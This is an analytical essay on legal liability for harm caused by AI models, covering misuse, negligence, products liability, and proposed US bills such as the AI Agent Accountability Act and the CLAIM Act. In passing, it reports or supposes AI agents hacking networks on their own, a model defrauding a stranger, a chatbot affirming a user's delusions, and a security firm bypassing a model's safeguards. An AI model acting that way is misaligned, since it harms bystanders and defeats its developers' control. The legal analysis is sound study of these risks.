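The court distinguished an earlier California case about power tools that worked only with grinding discs that threw off harmful dust. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), another case about asbestos on Navy ships, the US Supreme Court went further under maritime law. It held that a manufacturer must warn of the danger if its product requires a part that the manufacturer knows is likely to make the combination dangerous, and the manufacturer has no reason to think users will realise this.

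A general-purpose model requires no dangerous addition, so *O'Neil* would usually protect its developer. The protection would be weaker if the developer's engineers had helped a customer build the harmful product. It would not apply if the flaw was in the original model, such as a tendency to invent drug doses that carried over into every product built on it.

### Who pays the criminal's share

Even if the developer is liable, it may not owe the full amount. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect all the damages from any one wrongdoer, who can then try to recover the others' shares. Many states have restricted this rule, and some make each defendant pay only its own share.

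Suppose the developer in the hospital case had been careless, and a jury awarded the family $1 million for financial losses and $2 million for the loss of the patient's companionship. The jury assigned 80% of the responsibility to the intruder, whom nobody can find, and 20% to the developer.

- With joint and several liability, the developer pays $3 million.
- If each defendant pays only its share, the developer pays $600,000.
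- In California, which keeps joint liability for financial losses only, the developer pays $1 million plus 20% of $2 million, or $1.4 million.

The third Restatement recommends an exception that would help the family. Under it, a defendant who failed to protect someone from a specific risk of deliberate harm would also pay the share of damages assigned to the person who did the harm.

Apportionment could badly weaken strict liability for misuse. A jury dividing responsibility between a careful company and a criminal will probably assign nearly all of it to the criminal. In a state where each defendant pays only its share, a victim's family could win under strict liability and still collect very little. To prevent this, a statute on misuse would need to make developers jointly liable.

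### Three examples of misuse

Ramakrishnan uses three examples to argue against a general rule of strict liability for misuse. In the first, a novice learns to code from a model and then steals from a crypto wallet. The model did what any good programming course does. Under a general rule, the better the model taught, the easier it would be for the wallet's owner to prove that the theft would not have happened without the model.

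In the second example, a model helps someone write and send emails faster, and he uses it to spread malware. Suppose he would have reached 1,000 people without the model but reaches 5,000 with it. The model accounts for 80% of the infections, so each victim can show that they probably would not have been infected without it. The developer would owe damages to all of them, even though the model only sped up ordinary office work.

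In the third example, which involves no criminal, a university badly retrains a model that diagnoses illnesses and harms patients with the result. A general rule would make the original developer pay for a mistake it did not make and may have had no chance to catch. *O'Neil* and the AI LEAD Act, the pending federal bill on products liability, both weigh against that result. Under the bill's text on congress.wiki, anyone who substantially modifies a system counts as a developer, so the university would be responsible for its own retraining.

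These results are hard to defend, particularly because a developer cannot charge for most of the benefit of teaching people to code or saving them time. But few advocates of strict liability want such a broad rule. Weil would require the harm to come from whatever makes frontier AI inherently dangerous, which should exclude harm from faster email. Logue's enterprise liability is closer to the broad rule. It would cover the university's patients but not the emptied wallet, because it is limited to physical injuries.

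If strict liability instead applied only to designing pathogens and to attacks that a model carries out by itself, it would cover none of the three examples. The owner of the wallet, the malware victims and the patients would all have to prove negligence, and the developer would probably win each case.

The strict rule would apply if the facts were slightly different. If the thief told the model to empty the wallet, and it found the flaw and took the money without further help, the developer would be strictly liable. The same would be true if the model wrote the malware, chose the targets and broke into their computers. One reason to treat a thief who gives an order differently from one who learns to code is that the developer supplies nearly all of the skill in the first case and only the lessons in the second, though the wallet's owner loses the same money in both. Diagnosing illnesses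 is not on the list, so the patients' claim would still depend on negligence.

A rule on pathogens would also have to explicitly address crime. A model can design a virus, but a person normally has to make and release it, and a court could treat that person's crime as the only legal cause of the deaths. LawAI warns that existing law may cut off liability in this way when someone commits a deliberate crime or alters a model. It recommends holding developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

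LawAI's list is of harms rather than capabilities. In the second example, if the emailed malware shut down a power station, the developer might be strictly liable because of the target, even though the model had only sped up the email. The drafters would need to specify how much a model must contribute to an attack. But the hospital patient's family would not have to show whether the intruder or the model contributed more, provided that a hospital counts as critical infrastructure.

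### AI as a platform

An electricity company is not liable when a forger uses its power to run a printer, and an internet provider is not liable for a customer's fraudulent emails. Policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposes similar protection for AI developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He describes frontier AI services as a form of "digital infrastructure" that will support a good deal of society's intellectual work. Under his proposal, developers could volunteer for oversight by private bodies, which the government would authorise and supervise. A developer that met a body's heightened standard of care would be protected from tort suits over its customers' misuse.

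*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that new technologies have often flourished when their makers had limited exposure to tort suits. Its examples include COVID vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and the internet.

The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google because the group had used their services. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that criminals also use mobile phones and email, and that a company isn't culpable merely for offering such a service to the public. The case was about a statute on knowingly helping terrorists, so it does not settle what liability a careless AI developer would face.

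The comparison works best for the novice coder, because the developer sold him something close to an ordinary education. It works less well when a model writes the malware, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can read the requests, while an electricity supplier cannot tell what its customers use the current for. Ball himself says that only a frontier developer can take primary responsibility for certain tasks, including monitoring for illicit requests. In *Taamneh*, the Court also stressed that the platforms had been largely passive, which is harder to claim for a model that writes the harmful code.

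The essay's examples are also less favourable to developers than they seem. American law requires rocket companies to insure against injuries to outsiders or show that they can pay for them. Congress protected the makers of COVID vaccines from most suits but set up a compensation fund, which has paid few claims. In both cases lawmakers gave injured people another possible source of money. Certification would make some accidents less likely but would not compensate the hospital patient's family.

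For ordinary losses, the Hyperdimensional essay suggests that AI companies and their business customers could agree in advance on who pays, in exchange for protection from tort claims. A reader replied that the hard question in AI liability is about injured people who have no contract with the developer. The essay allows for contract terms that compensate bystanders, but the patient would have had no part in negotiating them. The essay also concedes that such contracts would probably not be enough for catastrophic risks.

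A shield would change little for a careful developer, which would probably win a negligence suit anyway. It would matter most to people harmed by a certified developer's carelessness that the certifying body had missed.

### Open weights and missing evidence

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the control that would justify holding it responsible for misuse. It cannot monitor requests, close users' accounts or stop users from removing the safeguards. In 2025 Ball thought that the benefits of open frontier models probably still outweighed the added risk, but that this could change.

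More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open weights, arguing that they strengthen defence and transparency. Dario Amodei of Anthropic doubts that they do, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). The same report describes how Mindgard, a British security company, bypassed the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and obtained dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

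A developer might argue that whoever removed the safeguards created a different product and broke the chain of causation. That argument should be weak in negligence, because it is well known in the field that people remove safeguards. The developer's last chance to take care is when it decides whether to publish, so a court could ask whether publishing was reasonable given the safeguards that users would predictably remove.

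The more serious difficulty is proving which model the criminal used. If he used a model on the developer's servers, the family could demand the developer's logs. If he downloaded one, the only record might be on a computer the police never find. The malware left on the hospital's network may not show which model helped write it, or whether any did. Strict liability does not solve this, because the family must still connect the death to a particular developer's model.

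As a result, the developer that takes the greater risk can pay less. Suppose criminals do $100 million of damage with a hosted model and $200 million with an open-weight model. Victims can trace 80% of the hosted model's damage to its developer through the developer's logs, but only 20% of the open-weight model's damage to its developer. Under strict liability, the hosted model's developer pays $80 million and the open-weight model's developer pays $40 million.

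Courts have sometimes helped victims who could not identify the wrongdoer. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit his eye. California's Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women with tumours could not find out which company had made the DES, a drug, that their mothers took during pregnancy. The same court let them recover damages from each manufacturer according to its share of the market.

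Neither solution fits open models well. There were only two hunters, and both had been careless, whereas the hospital's intruder might have used any of dozens of models, and some of their developers were more careful than others. Dividing liability by market share worked for DES because every company made the drug to the same formula. AI models differ in how well they can hack, and nobody has a reliable count of the copies in use.

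Evidence of which model was used sometimes survives. Police may seize the intruder's computer with the model still on it, and some malware contacts a named model while it runs. When no such evidence survives, a legislature could create a presumption against developers of open models that were capable of the attack, but this would make some of them pay for crimes that involved someone else's model. The ARCH Act's five-year clause covers altered versions of a model but does not help a victim identify which model was used.

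### The Senate's AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to settle part of this question by amending federal hacking law. Hawley announced the plan on September 29, 2026, and promoted it the next day at a hearing he chaired on "rogue" AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Graham (2026) reported on October 1 in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the two senators had introduced it as a bill. Neither chamber appears to have passed it by early December.

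The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. As 葉 describes it, people who operate an AI agent would face criminal and civil liability if they knew it would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it had not put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both operators and developers.

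The sponsors are responding to a gap in current law. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must show the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. But nobody at the AI companies told the agents to break in. The new test for developers would be much easier to meet. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, argues that after several such incidents no company can say it did not know what its agents could do.

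A frontier developer could rarely deny that its agent was able to hack, so most cases would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. The bill therefore imposes a form of conduct-based liability. The hospital patient's family would probably lose under it too, because the developer tested its model and had safeguards. Liability under the bill could even be narrower than under ordinary negligence. Roll Call describes Hawley's plan as making companies liable for "reckless design", and recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk.

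The bill could help the victims of data theft more. Existing hacking law counts the cost of investigating a break-in and restoring data as a loss, so a company in Hugging Face's position might recover without showing physical damage. But the same law bars civil suits over the negligent design of software. Congress would have to make clear that this bar does not apply to the new claims against developers.

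At the hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers instead. Most Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. A week later, Representative Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Her bill is meant more directly for people like the patient's family, who never agreed to the developer's terms and may have nobody else to sue.

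## Rules that look at how the model behaved

Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would hold developers accountable for harm their agents cause, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The misconduct in the title therefore seems to be the AI's own. Under a behaviour-based rule like this, liability depends on what the model did on the occasion, such as deceiving a customer or breaking into a computer. If a model could commit fraud but never does, no liability arises. The victim's case starts from the model's actions, which are often easier to prove than the company's.

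The White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt American law covers rogue agents. Rossini (2026) also sees fundamental gaps in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, especially in the liability of the companies that develop the models.

### Two gaps in negligence

Suppose a chatbot tells a man with obvious delusions that his mother really is plotting against him, and he attacks her. To win a negligence suit, the mother has to prove that the developer was careless. She may have a record of what the model wrote, but the evidence about testing is in the company's files, and she needs an expert to explain it. Ramakrishnan expects that plaintiffs with facts this bad would usually find enough evidence to reach a jury. He is concerned about the cost of finding it, which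 lowers the settlement they can hope for and may stop some from suing.

Impartial experts may also be hard to hire. Many outsiders who understand frontier models used to work for the companies that develop them, and some probably still own shares in those companies. Independent testing groups rely on developers for access to the models, and professors also have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

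The other gap is harder to close because better evidence doesn't help. Courts impose a general duty of care to avoid injuring people or damaging property, but only narrow duties to avoid causing financial loss or distress. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly audited a company, and a lender that relied on their report lost money. New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim because the lender had no special relationship with the accountants.

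Ramakrishnan applies this rule to a model that defrauds someone to keep its user's online business profitable. Because the victim lost only money, she has no negligence claim against the developer, even if the developer carelessly failed to test the model for dishonesty. He argues that current law puts the developer in the same position as a parrot trainer whose bird escapes and gives out bad stock tips.

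Distress is almost as difficult to sue over. Courts allow negligence claims for it mainly from people who were in physical danger themselves, who saw a close relative die, or who had a special relationship with the defendant, such as a family whose undertaker mishandled a body. In *Gupta v. Asha Enterprises* (2011), a New Jersey court held that a restaurant that served meat to vegetarians had no duty to avoid causing them distress. A teenager drawn into sexual conversations by a chatbot would probably not fit any of these categories. A shopper wrongly locked inside a shop by an automated security system would have a similar problem, since most courts allow false imprisonment claims only when the confinement was intentional.

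A company that uses a model may be liable even when the developer isn't. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a discount later. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. He was the airline's customer, but if another company had built the chatbot, he would have had no relationship with that company.

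### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

To solve the problem of proof, Ramakrishnan would let the model's behaviour count as evidence of carelessness. The plaintiff would first have to show that the model had malfunctioned. He suggests courts could use either or both of two definitions. A model malfunctions if it does serious harm in a way that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a comparable human did it, or if it violates a clear expectation of safety held by its users or by other people. Encouraging a user to kill himself would meet either definition.

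The judge would then send the case to the jury even if the plaintiff had no other evidence of breach. In the milder version of the rule, the jury may infer carelessness but does not have to. In the stronger version, the developer loses on breach unless it proves that it probably took reasonable care. If the jurors find the evidence on breach evenly balanced, the developer wins that issue under the milder version and loses it under the stronger one.

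Neither version would require a court to depart far from existing law. *Res ipsa loquitur* already lets a jury infer negligence from some accidents, as in the Minnesota gas case. Its traditional form requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, but such control is little evidence of whether an AI developer was careless. The third Restatement instead allows the inference when accidents of that type ordinarily result from negligence by people in the defendant's position. Many states have a similar rule in products liability for goods that plainly malfunction.

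Ramakrishnan reasons that if a model behaves this badly, its developer either missed a tendency it should have found or knew about the tendency and released the model anyway. That inference is more reliable the more care reduces malfunctions. Suppose one of five developers is careless, all five have the same number of users, and the careless developer's model malfunctions 20 times as often as each of the others. The careless developer then accounts for 20 of every 24 malfunctions, or 83%, and a jury that infers carelessness from a malfunction will usually be right. If carelessness only triples the rate, the careless developer accounts for three of every seven malfunctions, or 43%, and the jury will be wrong more often than right.

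Nobody knows the real ratio. A chatbot that holds billions of conversations will probably do something terrible occasionally, however well its developer tested it, so there is reason to prefer the milder version, or to limit the rule to behaviour so bad that reasonable testing would almost certainly have caught it. Most of Ramakrishnan's examples involve such behaviour.

He also considers the objection that plaintiffs who no longer need evidence of carelessness will stop looking for it, so the public will learn less about how AI companies work. He doubts they would stop, because punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, and the families suing OpenAI have alleged that it rushed safety testing. He also thinks it may be wrong to make an injured person with a good claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits everyone else.

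The rule would help the hospital patient's family, but perhaps not enough. If the model itself broke into the network, it did something that would be a crime for a human, so the family could reach a jury. The developer would then produce its testing records, and if the jurors believed them, the developer would win even under the stronger version of the rule. The family's main gain would be the prospect of a trial, which might persuade the developer to settle.

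The developer might also dispute that the model malfunctioned. Suppose the intruder convinced the model that he worked for the hospital and had permission to test its security. A human who reasonably believed that might not have committed a crime, so the family would have to rely on the other definition and argue that people expect a model not to be deceived by such a story.

### Borrowing a duty from crimes and intentional torts

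Inferring breach does not help a victim of fraud, because the developer still owed her no duty. Ramakrishnan thinks a general duty to avoid causing financial loss or distress would be far too broad a remedy. Under such a duty, users who grieved when OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in 2025 might have been able to sue. Even a duty to avoid enabling other people's fraud would be too broad, since it could expose a coding teacher to a lawsuit over a former pupil's fraud.

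He proposes a narrower duty, to take care not to release AI agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. Courts would use existing law to define the wrong. In a fraud case, a court would apply the tort of deceit and ask whether the model made a false statement, whether it did so in the way a human deceiver would, and whether the victim reasonably relied on it and lost money. The victim would still have to prove that the developer was careless in failing to prevent the fraud. But if the court also adopted the malfunction rule, the fraud would also be evidence of carelessness. Together, the two changes would let the victim get her case to a jury largely by proving what the model did to her.

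Ramakrishnan gives several reasons for imposing this duty. Developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and he argues that they should not be able to deny responsibility for it now. This is probably his weakest reason because, as he acknowledges, the victim will rarely have relied on the promise. He also points out that courts have created new torts before, such as those protecting privacy, when existing ones had fallen behind what most people considered wrong.

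The New York case *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) gives Ramakrishnan better support. An investment bank's employee had defrauded a third party, and the state's highest court let the victim pursue a negligent supervision claim against the bank because it allegedly knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. A dissenting judge objected that the victim had lost only money. A developer whose tests had caught a model deceiving people would be in a similar position to the bank, and Ramakrishnan adds that the developer would have created the wrongdoer rather than just hired it.

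The same method could help a company in Hugging Face's position. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent emails criticising Intel to thousands of its workers. California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim because the messages had not damaged its computers or stopped them from working properly. If an AI agent enters a company's systems without breaking anything, the company might lose for the same reason, even if it spends a great deal on investigating. Ramakrishnan suggests that a court could borrow from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, to create a duty that covers the cost of the investigation.

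But a judge might hesitate to create the duty, because that Act rules out civil suits over negligently designed software. A state legislature could create it more safely.

Some borrowed duties would cover more conduct than the original wrong does. Publishing someone's private information, for example, is a tort in California only if the publisher was at least reckless. A duty on developers to take care that their models don't publish such information would make them liable for mere negligence. Ramakrishnan thinks the case for the duty is strong, but he admits it could be a heavy burden on developers.

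### When a model counts as a product

Products liability is another way for plaintiffs to avoid having to prove carelessness. The judge in *Garcia* treated the Character.AI app as a product for some purposes, but courts disagree about other software. In 2023 a federal judge in California held that certain features of social media platforms were products. The same year, a state judge there held that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue. MultiState reports that bills in Illinois, New York and other states would settle the question for AI by applying products liability to it.

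If a model is a product, the plaintiff has to show a defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item that the rest of the product line doesn't share, such as a crack in one bottle. This seldom fits AI, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. A design defect affects the whole line, and American courts use two main tests for it. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than its users would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, given what a safer design would have cost. A product can also be defective if it lacks an adequate warning.

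The risk-utility test resembles negligence, but it can require the plaintiff to prove much less. California's standard jury instruction requires her to prove that the defendant made or sold the product and that its design was a substantial factor in her injury. The defendant then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This test is close to Ramakrishnan's stronger malfunction rule, except that the plaintiff doesn't need to show a malfunction. The hospital patient's family could use the test if a California court treated the model as a product, although the developer could point to many benefits.

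Ramakrishnan is open to treating models as products but worries that jurors would ask the wrong questions. Developers don't design most of a model's behaviour, because training finds the model's parameters through an automated trial-and-error search. If the real complaint is that the company did too little testing, an instruction about "an alternative design" will confuse the jury. The instruction fits even less well if an employee failed to act on an alert about a suspicious customer, because there may be nothing wrong with the model.

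A plaintiff can usually claim negligence as well, but losing the design claim can weaken the negligence claim. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeal court held that a jury could not find a car's design sound and also find that General Motors had designed it negligently.

A different weakness of the consumer expectations test is that it leaves out people who never used the product. In the Oklahoma City bombing case, the court rejected the victims' claim partly because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. The hospital patient is in much the same position, because a model that breaks into networks may be doing exactly what a customer in the security business expects.

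### The perfection tax

Geistfeld, who is in charge of drafting the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, warned in July 2026 that one part of products liability could punish developers for adding safety measures. The third Restatement defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design, and it treats malfunctions the same way. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate when its sensors register certain physical triggers. If it does and the passenger is still hurt, the airbag has not malfunctioned, because it worked as intended.

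Developers usually intend an AI safety measure to achieve safety itself, for example by avoiding crashes or blocking harmful content. Any harm the measure was supposed to prevent therefore departs from the intended result and counts as a malfunction. The developer would be strictly liable for each failure, even if nobody could have avoided it. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax".

Suppose a chatbot would give 1,000 dangerous answers a year without a filter, and a filter blocks 990 of them. Under this reading, the developer is strictly liable for any injuries from the other ten, because the filter was meant to stop them. A rival chatbot with no filter gives all 1,000 answers, but none of them departs from its design, so its victims have to prove that the design was defective. They might well succeed, but their case is harder even though the chatbot is more dangerous.

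Geistfeld would return to what he sees as the original meaning of section 402A of the second Restatement, which introduced strict products liability. In his view, the section created a form of warranty, and liability depends on whether the product performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. If the developer adequately warns about the remaining dangers, consumers don't expect perfection, so one bad answer is not automatically a malfunction.

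Geistfeld identifies a flaw in the third Restatement's definition, but a court might avoid it without going back to section 402A. Because every copy of a model shares the same filter, a judge could treat the filter's mistakes as a design question and ask whether a better filter was available. Geistfeld's solution also does less for bystanders than for users. A warning in an app may change what its users expect, but the hospital patient never saw it. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule mostly avoids the tax, since a developer with a good filter could use the filter as evidence of care.

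### Internal use, stolen weights and free downloads

Products liability applies only when a company sells or otherwise distributes a product. OpenAI had not sold or distributed the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, so products liability would not cover the prototype's part in it even if every state treated AI models as products.

Products liability also doesn't apply if a developer guards a model's weights badly and a thief uses them to kill people, because the developer has not distributed anything, but negligence can apply. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), a case about a man killed in the 2001 anthrax attacks, Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory holding anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. A developer that lends a dangerous model to an outside tester without checking who works there could be liable in negligence on similar grounds,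 but not in products liability.

A company that publishes a model's weights for free is harder to classify. Some companies do this for commercial reasons, such as increasing demand for something else they sell, and a court could treat that as commercial distribution. If a company has no commercial motive, products liability almost certainly doesn't apply.

Courts could extend the doctrine to free releases, but Ramakrishnan points out that this would also make hobbyists liable. Everyone in a product's chain of distribution is liable for its defects, including the shop that sold it. If a developer that gives its model away counts as a distributor, so does a hobbyist who downloads the model and builds a free app with it. Courts could make an exception for hobbyists, but too many exceptions would make the law unpredictable. This is a good reason to keep negligence available in every state, even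 where the law treats models as products.

### The European directives

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, a point on which American courts are divided. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to bring their laws into line with it. An injured person in Europe should therefore have less trouble persuading a court that an AI system is a product, though she will still have to establish a defect.

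Under the directive's 1985 predecessor, a product was defective if it did not provide the safety that "a person is entitled to expect". Ramakrishnan notes that this wording arguably avoids the American focus on consumers. A hospital patient, for example, may be entitled to expect that someone else's software won't shut down the ward. The word "entitled" also doesn't require perfect safety, so a European court could address Geistfeld's problem.

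The EU also considered a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Claims outside products liability will therefore still depend largely on each country's own law.

### Treating the model as an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer normally has to pay for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Several scholars would extend this rule to AI, making a developer or user liable whenever a model did something that would be a tort if a human did it. This would help someone defrauded by an AI sales agent, because deceit is a tort even when the only loss is money.

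LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a tort, and that the law does not currently recognise torts by software. LawAI would rather give AI agents legal duties of their own than pretend that a human had acted. Ramakrishnan thinks intentional wrongs are fairly easy to handle under either approach. If a model hires a hitman to achieve a goal, he would say that it intended the killing, whether or not it is conscious.

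Negligence by a model is much harder to define, because a court would have to decide what a reasonable model would have done. One suggestion is to compare error rates. Suppose doctors miss 6% of cases of a disease and a diagnostic model misses 4%. Under this test, the model would never be negligent because its overall error rate is lower, even when it missed something any doctor would have seen.

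The comparison also stops working once most doctors use the model, because their error rate will then be close to the model's own, and the model can hardly fall below that standard. Other tasks are ones that no human does. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI assistant that runs a whole house and accidentally burns it down. If the court compared the assistant with other AI systems instead, it would have to decide whether they needed to have the same design or the same computing power.

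He gives other examples where the result would depend on irrelevant details. In one, a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model made this up, it was arguably negligent, and the developer pays. If it relied on a faulty database the developer supplied, the model may have acted reasonably, and the developer would owe nothing under vicarious liability. Yet the developer seems more at fault in the second case.

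Vicarious liability also has limits that would matter more for AI than for people. An employer isn't liable for what an employee does on an unrelated personal venture. If an AI agent that is supposed to be buying party supplies starts defrauding a stranger in an unrelated conversation, its user and developer could argue that it was acting outside the scope of its task. Once someone downloads an open-weight model, it no longer acts on its developer's behalf in any ordinary sense. Ramakrishnan compares the developer of such a model to a charity that gives a young man job training and is not liable for what he later does at work.

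A German court avoided these questions in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court treated the summaries as an expression of the company's own business and rejected the defence that users could check the answers. He compares the choice to the old distinction between a telephone company, which isn't liable for what its callers say, and a newspaper, which is liable for what it prints. Treating a model's words as the company's own works well for a summary that Google publishes on its own site. It would work less well for an agent that carries out a customer's instructions, because the customer partly determines what the agent does.

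### California's AB 316 and the federal bills

California enacted part of a behaviour-based rule in AB 316, the 2025 statute that bars the autonomy defence. The statute doesn't create a new claim, so a victim still has to establish a duty, a breach and causation, and a developer can still argue that it took reasonable care. The victim of a fraudulent sales agent would lose for lack of a duty before the autonomy defence came up.

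The AI LEAD Act would go further by classifying AI systems as products nationwide. According to Leake & Andersson, developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and defects that made a system unreasonably dangerous when it was deployed. The bill refers to the "development or process used to produce" the system, where traditional products liability law refers to manufacturing. That wording might let a victim base a claim directly on poor testing, which would answer one of Ramakrishnan's objections to products liability.

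The bill would be more lenient toward companies that only deploy a model. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that these deployers could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without permission, but could ask a court to dismiss them from a suit if the developer was available and solvent. This would put most of the cost on the developer, while letting victims sue the deployer if the developer had gone bankrupt.

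It would also apply to any suit filed after its enactment, no matter when the injury happened, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. A family whose child died years earlier might therefore gain a claim if the deadline for suing had not passed. Foreign developers would have to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers before offering their systems there. This would make it easier to sue a company like Moonshot, but not to collect a judgment from it.

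Congress has not passed the AI LEAD Act, and the CLAIM Act is at an earlier stage. Trahan released it on October 7, 2026 as a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework on catastrophic risks from AI the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

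### One rule for every injury, or several

Under Logue's enterprise liability, described earlier, the mother whose son attacked her would have to show only that the chatbot's use had led to her injury, not that the chatbot had malfunctioned. This would close the gap in proof completely. But the rule covers only physical injuries, so it would not help the fraud victim or the severely distressed teenager.

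It would also make companies pay in some cases where the model behaved well. If a diagnostic model gives the best answer any doctor could have given, and the recommended treatment still injures the patient, the developer might be liable. Logue would accept this to get stronger incentives and simpler claims. Under a behaviour-based rule, the patient would have no claim, because nothing went wrong with the model.

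According to Ramakrishnan's summary, Abraham and Sharkey would choose different rules for different uses and harms, and would impose no liability for some harms. Their approach differs from most others in accepting that some losses from AI should stay with the people who suffer them. Courts already do something similar when they allow claims for broken bones but not for most lost profits.

Sorting cases by how the AI is used is harder than sorting them by the type of harm. The same general-purpose agent might give a patient bad advice about her medicine, order it from the wrong pharmacy and send her records to a stranger. Abraham and Sharkey's scheme could require a court to apply a different rule to each mistake, and the developer could not tell in advance which rule would govern its model. A behaviour-based rule would be easier to apply, because the court would classify what the agent had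 done instead of what kind of product it was.

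## How each rule changes what developers do

A liability rule can change what a company does before anyone sues, because a company that expects to pay for an injury has a reason to prevent it. Capability-based rules depend on strict liability, which gives developers different reasons to prevent injuries than negligence does. The two are easiest to compare for a developer that can pay any judgment against it, since one that would go bankrupt first has less to lose.

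### Taking care and doing less

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the standard economic analysis. Shavell separates people's level of care from their activity level, which is how much of something risky they do. In his main example, drivers hit pedestrians, whose behaviour he holds fixed at first. If courts set the standard of care correctly, both rules lead drivers to take every precaution that saves more in expected harm than it costs. Drivers do this to avoid liability altogether under negligence, and to reduce the damages they will have to pay under strict liability.

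Negligence and strict liability differ in whether a driver pays for accidents that happen even though he drove carefully. Under negligence he doesn't, so he may go for a drive on a whim even if the expected harm to pedestrians is greater than his enjoyment. Under strict liability he has to take that harm into account because he pays for it.

In his later article on uncommon activities, Shavell gives the example of a trip that costs the driver $50 in precautions and still creates $70 of expected harm to others. The trip is worth taking only if the driver values it at more than $120. Under negligence he bears only the $50, so he will take a trip he values at $60, which leaves society $60 worse off.

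Suppose that even after all reasonable precautions, releasing an AI model would earn the developer $15 million and cause $20 million of expected harm to other people. Under negligence the developer owes nothing for that harm, so it releases the model. Under strict liability it would expect to lose $5 million, so it holds the model back. If nobody else gains from the release, strict liability gives the right result.

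The example assumes that a court would not find the release itself negligent, a point on which Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) compares asking whether a release was negligent to asking whether an SUV driver's trip was worth the risk. When the driver hits a pedestrian, courts instead ask whether he was, say, drunk or speeding. In *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, Weil treats the harm that reasonable people leave others to bear as the main problem with the Hand formula.

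Strict liability can also lead companies to take more care than negligence does, because courts cannot assess every precaution. Shavell imagines a construction firm with an old crane. Victims might struggle to prove that the firm should have replaced it, so negligence gives the firm little reason to replace it. A strictly liable firm will replace the crane if that costs less than the accidents it would prevent. An AI developer makes many such choices, including how much time its best researchers spend reading a model's unusual outputs. If $1 million of their time would prevent $5 million of expected harm, strict liability gives the company a reason to spend it, even if no court could say how much reading was reasonable.

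Courts' mistakes can also make negligence too demanding. A company that can't predict where a jury will set the standard may take excessive precautions to avoid liability.

### What victims and users can do

The advantages are reversed for victims, as Sykes argued about people who live beside a railway yard. If drivers are strictly liable, careful pedestrians are compensated and so have less financial reason to avoid dangerous roads. Shavell proved that no rule based only on the two sides' care and the harm done can make both behave efficiently, because each would have to bear the whole loss to choose the right activity level, and they can't both bear it.

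The choice therefore depends on whether the injurer's or the victim's behaviour matters more. Shavell thinks the injurer's usually does, though he relies on intuition rather than data. One of his reasons is that people who risk serious injury already have a strong motive to protect themselves, regardless of the law. A company that might lose only data or money has a weaker motive than the hospital patient. If it expects an AI developer to pay for any break-in, it may spend less on its own security, particularly on precautions whose absence a court would not notice.

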